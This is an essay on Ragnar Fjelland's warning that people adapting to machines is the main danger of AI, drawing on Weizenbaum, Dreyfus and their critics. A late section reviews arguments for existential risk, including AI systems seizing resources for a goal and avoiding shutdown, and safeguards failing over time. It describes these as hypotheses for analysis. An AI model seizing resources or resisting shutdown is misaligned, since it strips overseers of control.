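# Ragnar Fjelland's warning that the real danger is humans adapting to machines

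## What Fjelland wrote about the danger

Ragnar Fjelland (born 1947) is a Norwegian physicist and philosopher, and professor emeritus at the University of Bergen. According to the university's page *Ragnar Fjelland*, he studied structural physics and then philosophy, and was a professor of the theory of science there from 1993 to 2014.

Fjelland argues that computers will never acquire general intelligence but may still do serious harm. The harm comes from people who overrate machines, let their own abilities lapse and accept a narrower idea of what knowledge is. Better-known warnings about AI concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and usually involve a machine that its makers can no longer control.

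His case depends on a distinction between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial narrow intelligence (ANI). AGI would have the breadth of human intelligence and be able to handle new kinds of problem, while ANI is made for particular tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was ANI. It excelled at a task that takes intelligence when people do it, but no one would claim it had general intelligence. Fjelland (2020) insists in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* that advances in ANI are not advances in AGI.

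Two further ideas explain why he thinks the gap will never close. The first is tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled action but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, the scientist and philosopher who introduced the term, used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and so stays upright by riding a series of small curves. For a given angle of unbalance, the curvature of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and knowing the formula would not make anyone a better rider.

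Being in the world means having a body, an upbringing and a culture, and acting among things and people. Fjelland illustrates this with a story by the American author Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist treats patients who suffer from nightmares, suicidal thoughts and the conviction that someone who means them harm is watching them. They all get worse despite his efforts. Roszak then reveals that the office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and the patients are prisoners there. Fjelland comments that nothing about their brain chemistry would help an observer understand them. The observer has to know their situation, and can grasp it, at least in part, by living in the same world as they do.

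Fjelland came to both ideas largely through the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He also draws on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who distinguished judgment from calculation. By judgment, Weizenbaum meant weighing a concrete situation, including the values involved, and by calculation he meant following a procedure that a computer could run.

### The 2020 paper

Fjelland's argument against AGI is based on causation. If A correlates with B, then B correlates with A, so no number of correlations can show which one causes the other. Finding out requires intervening, for instance by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect disappears. Fjelland argues that computers cannot do this because they do not act in the world, and that for the same reason they do not understand what they are told. He tried Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several annual competitions for the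 most human-like program. When he asked whose hand he would be holding if the two of them shook hands, it called the question dumb but could not explain why, which any child could do. He grants that neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of explicit rules, have mastered a kind of tacit knowledge in the board game Go, but he says this knowledge belongs to an idealized world of numbers and models, not the world people live in. He concludes that AGI is unattainable in principle and that trying to build it is a dead end.

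Fjelland devotes much less of the paper to harm. At the end of the introduction, he says he will show that the belief in AGI is harmful. When people overestimate technology and underestimate human skills, he argues, they will in many cases "replace something that works well with something that is inferior." He thinks the "overestimation of technology is closely connected with the underestimation of humans."

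Fjelland wrote that arguments that a computer can duplicate a human activity often presuppose a simplified and distorted account of that activity, and the computer looks good when measured against that account. His main example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who reasoned that if emotions and desires are only biochemical algorithms, computers could decipher them better than any human, and so could do better at driving among pedestrians, lending money to strangers or negotiating a deal. Accepting that emotions and desires are only algorithms already reduces the negotiator's work to something a machine could do.

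Fjelland gives little evidence of harm. IBM tried to turn Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, into a medical super-doctor, and ended up with assistants for routine tasks. Another project analyzed more than five million English books and reported, among other things, how quickly fame now fades. Two enthusiasts for digital technology called this better science, but Fjelland thinks it supports the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that too many dollars may chase too few ideas. In his introduction, Fjelland had promised to show a practice that worked well giving way to a worse one, but these examples show only disappointment and poorly spent money. In 2020, his claim about harm was therefore still a prediction, though one with a plausible mechanism.

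Fjelland mentions people adapting to machines in a passage on Big Data, the use of mathematical methods to find correlations in huge amounts of data. Its advocates, he writes, see no need for computers with human-like intelligence: "we may change our thinking to be like the computers." He presents this as what he takes the advocates to imply, citing Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier's *Big Data*, and not as a forecast of his own. The change would mean giving up the search for causes and settling for correlations. Fjelland objects that this makes for bad science. Data do not speak for themselves, he argues, since people select them and relate them to models, and Google's attempt to track influenza through search queries shows how correlations can mislead. He does not say that people are in fact starting to think like computers, or that this is the greatest danger AI poses. In the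 paper's last sentence, he says only that Dreyfus's arguments against general AI "are still valid."

In April 2024, Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, ranked the philosophy paper tenth for attention among 2,731 publications from the same journal.

### The 2024 paper

Fjelland gave a fuller warning in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (2024), a response to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Fjelland accepts their argument but disagrees with them that it is reassuring. He considers what technology does to people just as important as what it can do.

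Fjelland begins with *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play in which the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" for a technical device. An island factory produces artificial workers on the principle that the best worker is the cheapest one, with the fewest needs. The robots take no pleasure in music or a walk. They can repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word but never come up with anything new. According to a line in the play, they would make very good university lecturers. A few robots that are more intelligent than the rest lead a revolt in which the robots kill nearly everyone in the factory.

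Fjelland dismisses the revolt because he believes machines will never rule in the way Čapek described. He is more interested in the managers, who realize while trapped in the factory that they were so busy making and selling robots that they forgot what matters in life. Fjelland writes that Čapek noticed that technology does something to people but still missed "the real problem: How technology changes us." This is the closest either paper comes to saying that the real danger is humans adapting to machines, which is a paraphrase of his position and not a quotation. His worry predates chatbots. His Norwegian publications include a contribution to a 1992 program series whose title translates as "When the machines think for us", and a 2017 item whose title asks whether we leave too much to the machines.

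Fjelland writes that computers may "still rule", but he tells readers not to take the phrase literally. His explanation starts with the beliefs of technologists. As he reads them, Galileo and Descartes abolished the difference between the natural and the artificial and treated the world as a machine. Many technologists have inherited this picture. They think they discover their inventions, much as a scientist discovers a law, and that the inventions could not in principle have been different. Fjelland finds the most interesting version of this view in Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, whose theses include the inevitability of technological progress and a moral obligation to increase technology. Fjelland calls this metaphysics, but because many leading people in Silicon Valley share the view, he concludes that computers may rule the world without general intelligence.

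That step is quick and leaves out a premise, presumably that people who consider a development inevitable stop asking whether they want it and merely prepare for it. On this reading, people give up choices they could have made, and technology determines what happens by default, even though no one hands power to a computer. Fjelland does not consider the possible objection that the rulers in this picture are the heads of technology companies, and that "computers may rule" is a misleading description of their influence.

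Fjelland takes some of the more familiar fears seriously. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fjelland rejects its statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", but he agrees that propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs are real threats. He adds surveillance, in democracies as well as in China. The letter also raised the prospect of nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace humanity. Fjelland does not include this among the threats, which is consistent with his view that such minds are impossible.

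The 2024 paper then narrows to how AI changes the way people acquire skills and knowledge, and even what they take knowledge to be. Fjelland first describes the "degeneration effect," in which skills that people do not practice tend to decay. He probably borrowed the term from Nicholas Carr's *The Glass Cage*, a book about automation whose fourth chapter has that title. His examples, a plane crash and the grounding of a passenger ship, come from the same book. Fjelland traces the decay to a habit of "blindly trusting technology," which leads people to stop using skills they once had and to overlook even obvious warnings.

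Fjelland does not regret the loss of every ability. Plato told of an Egyptian king who objected that writing would weaken his people's memory, and Fjelland thinks the king was right but that writing was worth the loss. He retells a story by the technology columnist David Pogue, whose father offered him five dollars to memorize the list of American presidents. Pogue offered his own son ten, but the boy saw no point because everybody has a smartphone. Fjelland agrees with the boy about lists, but he is concerned about reading. People who search the internet retrieve fragments, which are useful if they already have the background to place them. Without that background, he warns, they become more ignorant, because they now think they know something.

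Fjelland sets aside cheating with chatbots, since he supposes that software will soon be able to detect machine-made text, and asks what happens when people use a chatbot honestly, as a tool. He compares writing with mathematics, which students learn by working through exercises and proofs, not by memorizing procedures. Someone may apply the formula for a normal distribution without being able to derive it, but a person who can only follow procedures is always in danger of serious error. Writing a text from scratch serves the same purpose in other subjects as exercises do in mathematics, because it forces the writer to connect facts that would otherwise remain separate. He writes that being unable to give an example or explain a problem in one's own words is a well-known sign of a lack of understanding. If people lose the ability to read long texts and write independently, he warns, "then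 we will have a problem". The problem will be worse if they do not notice it, and they may not, because a chatbot that is always at hand may give them the illusion of mastering the world.

Fjelland argues mostly from experience. He reports that students' texts sometimes improved dramatically when they followed his advice to use their own words, but he cites no measurements of how chatbots affect writing or understanding. In 2024 he described the loss as a possibility.

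### Over-trust, loss of skill and the remaking of tasks

Fjelland tends to conflate several claims that need different evidence. In the phrase about blind trust, for example, he attributes the decay of skills to too much confidence, though either can occur without the other.

Over-trust is relying on a machine's output when it is wrong or unfit for the task. Psychologists call the resulting errors automation bias. Even an officer with excellent seamanship can over-trust a machine on a single night. To detect over-trust, a researcher would give people faulty machine advice and count how often they follow it.

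Loss of skill, which is the degeneration effect in the strict sense, happens when people stop practicing an ability because a machine does the work. It can happen even if the machine never makes mistakes and people trust it exactly as much as they should. It becomes visible when people have to manage without the machine. Whether it matters depends on the skill, as Fjelland's verdict on the list of presidents implies.

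Remaking tasks to suit machines means redefining a job, a rule or a standard of knowledge so that it covers only what a machine can handle. Suppose a school replaces essays with questions that software can grade. Its teachers may still be able to judge an essay, and the software may grade without a mistake, but the school now requires different work from its pupils. Experiments on individual users would miss such a change; detecting it requires comparing what institutions required before and after. "Adapting to machines" describes this claim better than the other two, and Fjelland develops it least. He offers his reading of the Big Data advocates, his observation that people simplify an activity before they declare that a computer can perform it, and the writer Johann Hari's comment that people learn from Twitter to understand the world in statements of 280 characters.

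## The case for the warning, from Weizenbaum and Dreyfus onward

The worry that people remake themselves and their work to suit machines is at least half a century old. Hubert Dreyfus stated it in 1972, near the end of a long argument that computers could not have human intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stated it in 1976, after watching how people treated a program he had written. Unlike Dreyfus's version, Weizenbaum's mostly does not depend on a limit to what machines can do, so someone who doubts Fjelland's claim that AGI is impossible can still accept most of it.

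### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. A user typed English sentences on a typewriter connected to a computer. The program composed replies using a language analyzer and a script, which was a set of rules for one subject, such as cooking eggs or managing a bank account. The most famous script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who draws patients out by reflecting their statements back to them. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program printed her sentence back with the pronouns switched. Angus (1979) explains in *Wisdom and Machines* that the role was convenient because the patient supplied the knowledge of the world that the program lacked.

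Weizenbaum described how people reacted to ELIZA in the introduction to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the magazine *Computers and People* (1976) reprinted. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested examining a night's conversations, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." Others thought ELIZA was a general solution to the problem of making computers understand language, although he had written that no general solution was possible.

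The psychiatrists disturbed Weizenbaum most. One group, led by Dr. Colby, imagined a computer system that could handle several hundred patients an hour, and described the human therapist as "an information processor and decision maker" with a set of rules. Weizenbaum asked what such psychiatrists must think they are doing when they treat a patient. Anyone who thinks a parody of one interviewing technique captures something essential about therapy has already reduced therapy to technique. Fjelland later made the same complaint about Harari's negotiator.

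Weizenbaum also explained why people overestimate computers. Most people do not know how a computer works, so they explain its feats by the only analogy they have, their own thinking. A person who could hold up ELIZA's side of a conversation could do a great deal else, and people assume the same of the program. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the secretary knew what ELIZA was. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recalls that OpenAI's head of safety, who presumably also knew how ChatGPT worked, reported a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with its voice mode.

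Weizenbaum thought the mechanical picture of human beings was older than computers, which strengthened pressures that already existed. He opened his introduction with Michael Polanyi, who in 1935, before there were electronic computers, heard the Soviet theoretician Nikolai Bukharin predict that science for its own sake would disappear under socialism because scientists would turn spontaneously to the problems of the Five Year Plan. Polanyi saw behind this prediction a mechanical conception of man that denied thought any power of its own. Weizenbaum also quoted Hannah Arendt on the Pentagon's policy makers, who took pride in their rationality and calculated when they should have judged. He argued that once people equate rationality with logic, they treat a conflict between races, or between a government and its citizens, as a failure of communication that better information handling can repair,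 and no longer consider that the two sides may want incompatible things.

### What computers ought not to do

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that a programmer can eventually write down, while choosing comes from judgment. In this sense, a doctor who reads a dose off a table is deciding, while a doctor who considers whether a frail patient would want the treatment at all is choosing.

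Weizenbaum concluded that computers should not do certain kinds of work. However intelligent machines become, he wrote, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans." He criticized Dreyfus for limiting himself to the technical question of what computers can do. Weizenbaum did not believe that a computer could imitate a person in every respect, but he thought that even if one could, people would have to ask what its proper place was. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, read him as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could in principle become.

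One of Weizenbaum's reasons is that a computer does not learn about the world as a child does, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. He grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may arrive at correct ones, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). He had warned in 1972 that no human would be responsible any longer for the machine's output, which would leave people with no basis for challenging it.

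Weizenbaum also objected to computer therapy because of how it might lead patients to see themselves. He told McCarthy that many surgeons spend so many years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew that they come to see everyone that way, themselves included. A surgeon needs some of that distance while operating, but in his view a patient must never be encouraged to regard himself as a mere object, and he feared that therapy by computer would necessarily do this. McCarthy saw no objection to such therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He was making a psychological prediction and had no patients' reports to support it. Some patients might use a program much as they use a workbook and think no less of themselves.

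Part of the book's argument depends on the state of technology. Angus quotes Weizenbaum as saying that since nobody can now make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." The repeated "now" makes this prohibition provisional. It would no longer apply to a wise computer, but the objections about responsibility and patients' self-image would remain.

By 1998 Weizenbaum had lost interest in arguing about whether AI was feasible. In an interview that Pörksen (2023) published in English as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he called such debates a losing game. He thought truly intelligent machines were generations away, but that people's image of themselves was already changing. He also refused to take comfort in AI's failures, because he believed that people who base human dignity on what computers cannot yet do are using the machine as the standard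 for judging human beings. That objection applies to Fjelland's 2020 argument, which defended human abilities largely by listing what computers lack.

### Dreyfus on experts and rules

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) traced the ambitions of AI back to Plato. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks Euthyphro, who is about to turn in his own father for murder in the name of piety, for a standard by which to judge whether any action is pious. Plato later demanded that all knowledge take the form of explicit definitions, so he held that a cook who works by taste has no knowledge. Two thousand years later, Leibniz hoped to settle controversies by calculation.

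Dreyfus objected that human concerns do not work like a table of objectives. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, but once he has found her, he becomes someone who needs her and sees her as what he had always lacked. Whole cultures can change in this way. In Dreyfus's account, Christianity led people to distrust heroism as a sign of pride and to see goodness in the sacrifices of saints. He concluded that there is no fixed human nature.

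The danger follows from this malleability. Dreyfus wrote that if the computer model becomes so strong that people think of themselves as digital devices, then, since machines cannot be like human beings, human beings may become progressively like machines. The risk, he wrote, is "not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings." He meant people who fit themselves into inflexible calculations and lose the flexible understanding that reasoning depends on. He gave the idea a single paragraph, at the end of a chapter on human needs, and offered little evidence beyond the growing influence of such thinking in psychology and social science. His argument also assumes that machines cannot become like humans, which leaves only humans to adapt. Without that premise, people might still come to think of themselves as devices, but it would be less clear that they were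 mistaken.

In 1986, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published a more concrete version in *Mind over Machine*, a study of how people acquire expertise. As *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey 2001) summarizes it, novices follow rules. A beginner at chess learns, for example, that knights should come out before bishops and that a rook is usually worth more than a bishop. Advanced beginners and competent players use such rules more and more loosely, as rules of thumb within situations they have come to know. A grandmaster draws on thousands of remembered situations to see the position, the possible moves and the likely replies at a glance, without applying any rules.

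The Dreyfus brothers aimed their argument at expert systems, programs meant to take over specialists' tasks. Engineers were building these programs by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into thousands of facts and rules. If experts no longer follow rules, this method captures only what an advanced student knows. Dreyfus thought such programs could be competent and useful but should not be given work that needs an expert.

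Dreyfus made a similar distinction for computer tutors. He had little against programs that set spelling or algebra exercises, except that they work so well that schools may overuse them. He thought programs that explain and advise were worse, because they treat the student as a follower of rules. Beginners can benefit from that for a while, but to become experts they must eventually let go of the rules, and the tutor holds them back. Students also learn to look for knowledge only in what someone can state explicitly, and to undervalue intuition. Dreyfus feared that people would eventually describe themselves as abstract thinking machines. Brey thinks this has happened to some extent, citing psychological studies that Sherry Turkle published in 1984.

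Part of this argument is dated. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by calculation, which Brey attributes to the fact that chess, unlike medicine and economics, can be made to resemble a finite search problem. Language models are a harder case for Dreyfus because they learn from examples rather than from rules that engineers extracted from experts. A tutor built on a language model need not present a subject as a set of rules. Dreyfus considered neural networks compatible with his account of intelligence, though he doubted that they could generalize as people do. His objection to rule-bound tutors therefore applies poorly to current tutors, but it applies better to institutions that turn their own work into rules.

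### The judge and the list

Brey works out a case of this kind that Dreyfus had not considered. A judge who sentences an offender considers the circumstances of the crime and the offender's background. On Dreyfus's account this requires expertise, so an expert system should not do it. Suppose a legislature now orders judges to derive each sentence from a list that covers the type of crime, the criminal record and other facts that anyone can verify. The judge still pronounces the sentence, but the work now consists of applying rules to data, which a merely competent program can do. A proposal to hand sentencing to a computer then looks reasonable, because the program would do the job as well as the judge now does.

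The computer did not improve in this story. Nobody trusted it too much, and the judge need not have lost any skill before the law changed.

The legislature may never have thought about computers and may have had the respectable aim of stopping two judges from handing down different sentences for the same offense. Brey therefore says that whether a program should take over depends largely on whether it was legitimate to formalize the domain and exclude intuitive judgment. He adds that the tendency to reduce human problems to calculable ones predates computers, but that computers greatly stimulated it. The warning about machines depends on that effect. To support it, someone has to show that legislatures and managers write lists because a machine can process them and would not have written them otherwise, whereas Brey's example shows only how that could happen.

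Two later writers described a similar danger. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished judgment from what computers do, which he called "reckoning". He feared that people would over-trust machines by relying on reckoning where a situation calls for judgment. He also feared that people impressed by the machines would come to expect only reckoning from one another, as the legislature does in Brey's example. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), the sociologist Harry Collins warned that surrender to stupid computers is a more serious danger than a takeover by brilliant ones.

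### Objections

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, summarized the argument of Weizenbaum's book. It holds that treating people as less than whole persons is wrong, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. It concludes that giving computers tasks that require understanding and empathy is wrong. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, found the idea of a whole person too vague to apply. He pointed out that it is sometimes better to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. Defenders of a sentencing list could say the same, since equal treatment means ignoring much of what makes each offender a particular person.

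Judgment is also hard to define. Angus, who admired the book, complained that Weizenbaum described calculation and its defects but left judgment undefined. He added that if good judgment merely means staying within an inherited context, nobody could use it to criticize a tradition. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objected in 2023 that Cantwell Smith's ideal of judgment is too lofty to guide the use of AI. Many human officials would presumably fall short of that ideal too.

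These criticisms make it hard to defend a general rule that reserves judgment for people, but they do less to weaken a complaint about a particular change. An opponent of the sentencing list needs no theory of judgment or ideal judge to point out that the list omits, say, whether a thief was feeding a child, and to argue that this should count.

Buchanan also thought that the danger lay mainly with poor managers. A competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them, and programmers can help by writing programs that display their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. This is a good answer to over-trust, but it assumes that managers keep the skills they need to notice a mistake, and Fjelland's degeneration effect would erode those skills. It also doesn't address the sentencing list, because even an excellent manager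 would find nothing to override in a program that applied the list correctly.

The book's anti-rationalism distressed Buchanan. Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to explain a refusal to treat life as an object, and he wanted scientists to refuse to do what they felt in their conscience was wrong. Buchanan answered that nobody knows what is in another person's conscience, so learning that someone has consulted it is not much comfort. He added that the public cannot make informed decisions about research if scientists withhold their reasons. He was right about that, and those who want to keep a task from machines owe the rest of society an explanation. Weizenbaum gave one in his reply to McCarthy, when he described what he thought computer therapy would do to patients.

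The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, a review he shared with McCarthy, questioned whether a mechanical picture of human beings is dangerous. The most savage tyrannies he could find, including Nazism, had believed in a special life force and claimed more than an equal share of it for one people or creed. Weizenbaum, who fled Nazi Germany as a boy, told Pörksen in 1998 that the Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin, and that calling people machines destroys respect for them in the same way. His comparison is an argument against degrading metaphors in general, but it does not answer Lederberg's point that tyrants have not needed the mechanical one. This dispute does not affect the narrower worry about therapists and judges. Lederberg shared some of that worry, agreeing that compassion and judgment draw on a lifetime of having been human, and that people must not neglect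 their responsibility for moral decisions.

Landgrebe and Smith are a different kind of critic because they agree with Fjelland that AGI is impossible. They argue that engineers can build a machine for a purpose only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behavior well enough. In their view, human intelligence belongs to a class of complex systems, studied in thermodynamics, whose possible states keep changing and whose behavior depends on context. They hold that no one can model such a system adequately, or therefore engineer a substitute for it. This argument does not cover what people will do with the machines they can build, and Landgrebe and Smith replied to Fjelland on that point in 2024.

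They conceded that relying on digital systems for basic tasks can weaken people's cognitive skills, and cited map reading, which every driver had mastered a generation ago and which is now rapidly disappearing. But they preferred to leave cultural criticism to others, because every technology destroys some parts of a culture while new ones emerge. They wrote that most people in every culture behave in stereotyped ways and that technology merely shifts them from one habit to another, such as from the rosary to the iPhone. In their view, this makes people no more stupid, and because the masses have relatively little interest in cognitive pursuits, it does not matter too much how they spend their time.

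The reply has some force against nostalgia. A critic who counts only the lost habits will always find decline, and Fjelland did not mourn the memorized list of presidents. But losing a skill that other people depend on is not much like exchanging one pastime for another. When a judge stops weighing circumstances, the offender suffers for it, however the judge spends the time saved. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's own concession about map reading, since a driver who can no longer find the way without a device has lost an ability and not just changed a habit.

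In the same exchange they answered Jana Sedlakova, who had argued that people will get used to conversational AI and adapt their own style of conversation to it. They replied that an intelligent user will remain aware that she is dealing with a machine and is only tricking herself for the moment into an apparent conversation. Weizenbaum's secretary presumably knew this when she asked him to leave the room, but she still treated the program as a confidant, so awareness alone is weak protection against the change Sedlakova expects.

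## The case that uncontrolled AI is the greater danger

Fjelland, Landgrebe and Smith disagreed about what machines do to people, but they agreed that machines would never escape human control. Other scientists have thought they might. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland quotes a 2014 article in which the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned that the creation of AI would be the greatest event in history, and perhaps the last. Fjelland took the article to be about AGI and responded that AGI is impossible, as he did to the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. If he is wrong, people who hand their work to machines may lose control of them as well as losing their own skills.

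### The argument for existential risk

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here can mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world in which AI systems govern but leave people largely free in their personal lives.

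They support the first premise partly by arguing that once AI systems are about as intelligent as people, they can work on improving AI themselves, and each improvement speeds up the next. Millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and of weapons could also threaten humanity by their number, even if none were far more intelligent than a person.

The second premise concerns goals. Companies want AI workers that will pursue the company's success over long periods, often at the expense of other people. Almost any goal also takes resources, and a system is more likely to reach its goal if nobody can switch it off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells a thought experiment that a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An advanced AI is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and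 takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Landgrebe and Smith reassure their readers partly by saying that machines will have no will of their own. But Minsky's machine doesn't need a will, at least in the sense of ambition or malice, because it only has to find an effective way to reach the goal it was given.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that people can't count on detecting and disabling dangerous systems, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate. To illustrate with an invented figure, if safeguards had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If that failure were bad enough, people would have no chance to fix the safeguards and try again.

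The three philosophers then list four ways humanity could survive. Science may stall before AI becomes powerful enough, or governments may ban the research. Failing that, the systems' goals may give them no reason to destroy people, or people may be able to control the systems. Destruction requires all four protections to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failing, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each protection a 90% chance of holding gets one in ten thousand, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%.

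These inputs are guesses, so the calculation doesn't measure the risk, but it does show how strong Fjelland's argument would have to be to make the risk negligible. Someone who is 90% sure that science will stall, and gives each of the other three protections a 50% chance of holding, arrives at a 1.25% chance that humanity is destroyed, which is high for such an outcome. Proving that AGI is impossible would not bring the figure to zero either, because the first protection also requires that science fail to produce a narrower system that a terrorist group could use to destroy humanity. Fjelland has no argument that a narrow system very good at designing viruses is impossible.

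The second premise is more doubtful than the first. Parties with different goals do not always fight, and people might deter AI systems or bargain with them. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter systems vastly more powerful than itself. Their doubt is reasonable if the gap in power is that large, but a smaller gap would leave more room for deterrence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing evidence that AI systems can undermine human control in certain scenarios, but judges that they are not yet capable enough to cause an actual loss of control.

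### Fjelland's expectations and AI in 2026

In 2020 Fjelland treated chatbots' blunders as signs of a limit in principle. He cited his own conversation with Mitsuku and a 2008 competition in which a judge asked a program what was wrong with the sentence "The four capital cities of England are three, Manchester and Liverpool" and got no meaningful answer. Current chatbots answer questions like this easily, and they can explain why it is odd to ask whose hand one is shaking. Fjelland wrote that computers fail at such questions because they are not in the world. Chatbots still have no body or childhood, so the failure must have had another cause.

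He also pointed out that DeepMind's game-playing systems could not adapt to changes in their environment, and that tiny changes could defeat them. This fairly described programs that had each learned one game. But a single language model now writes software, summarizes contracts and works on mathematical proofs. If Fjelland called this a large collection of narrow skills and treated every new success as narrow too, no evidence could count against his claim that advances in ANI are not advances in AGI.

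Fjelland could also answer that software and mathematics belong to the idealized world of numbers and models, where he had already accepted that computers had some success. This has some merit, but computers have also become good at ordinary conversation, which does not belong to that world.

Fjelland's test of causal reasoning is the hardest to settle. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie had asked how a machine could answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old, and called this the "mini-Turing test". Fjelland argued that computers would fail it because they cannot intervene in the world, as the physician John Snow did when he sealed a London water pump and a cholera epidemic ended. But people can answer causal questions without intervening themselves. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer learned it from others, as a chatbot does. Fjelland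 himself notes that the researchers who studied smoking had to compare existing groups of people, because nobody would wait decades for a trial.

Programs can now intervene as well, at least inside a computer, where they can change a line of code, run it and see whether an error disappears. AI may have other limits that are unrelated to intervening. Cappelen and colleagues report the view that larger language models will not learn to plan without a fundamentally new design, and the worry that there is too little human writing to train new generations of them. Both limits might slow AI for decades, but the three philosophers doubt that either would last for thousands of years.

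Fjelland has a better case in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, where he predicted that chatbots would "always remain unreliable" because a computer cannot distinguish an object from its representation. Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, still counted factual and logical mistakes among the fundamental challenges for systems that learn from data. In mathematics, a program that checks every step of a proof can catch such mistakes. No such program exists for a diagnosis or a legal opinion, but the prediction that chatbots will "always" be unreliable still goes well beyond the evidence.

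It is no longer clear what it means to say that computers are not in the world. Schuering and Schmid reviewed Dreyfus's claims and concluded that AI can display moral reasoning without engaging in it. On their account, a self-driving car that hits a pole to spare a person is carrying out its designers' instructions. They also found Dreyfus's statements too open-ended to refute easily. This is a problem for his defenders, because if a machine can do everything that was supposed to require understanding, we can no longer use its lack of understanding to predict what it will fail at. That lack may still matter to someone deciding whether to accept a machine's judgment, which was Weizenbaum's concern.

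Roszak's story of the psychiatrist in Buchenwald offers a more testable version. The doctor goes wrong because his patients' symptoms don't include the location of his office. A program, however intelligent, will go wrong in the same way whenever people leave the decisive circumstance out of what they tell it, whereas a doctor who is there can at least observe the surroundings.

### Whether the warning needs AGI to be impossible

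Most of Fjelland's warning does not depend on his argument against AGI, and some of it becomes more serious if machines keep improving. His 2020 claim that people will replace something that works well with something inferior is the most vulnerable part, because it applies only where the machine is worse, and every improvement removes some of those cases. Someone who keeps assuming that the machine is inferior can also do harm, for instance by persuading a patient to ignore a correct diagnosis.

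Over-trust also does harm only when the program makes errors, but a more accurate program does not always reduce that harm. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 10 cases out of 100 and its users catch half of the mistakes, so 5 get through. A better program is wrong in only 1 case out of 100, but its users have stopped checking and miss that mistake. They are still better off, even though they have become worse supervisors. The advantage disappears if they then give the program more important work, where one mistake does more harm than five did before.

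Better machines may deepen the loss of skill, because people stop practicing sooner and have less reason to start again. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that the decline can begin before the machine arrives. Firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to develop human ability in it, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. The paper calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who gives up translation because of what software may do in five years loses the skill before the software can replace it. Better machines do make some losses less serious, since a skill is worth less as a backup if the machine hardly ever fails. But this does not affect Fjelland's point about writing, which he valued for the understanding it produces in the writer.

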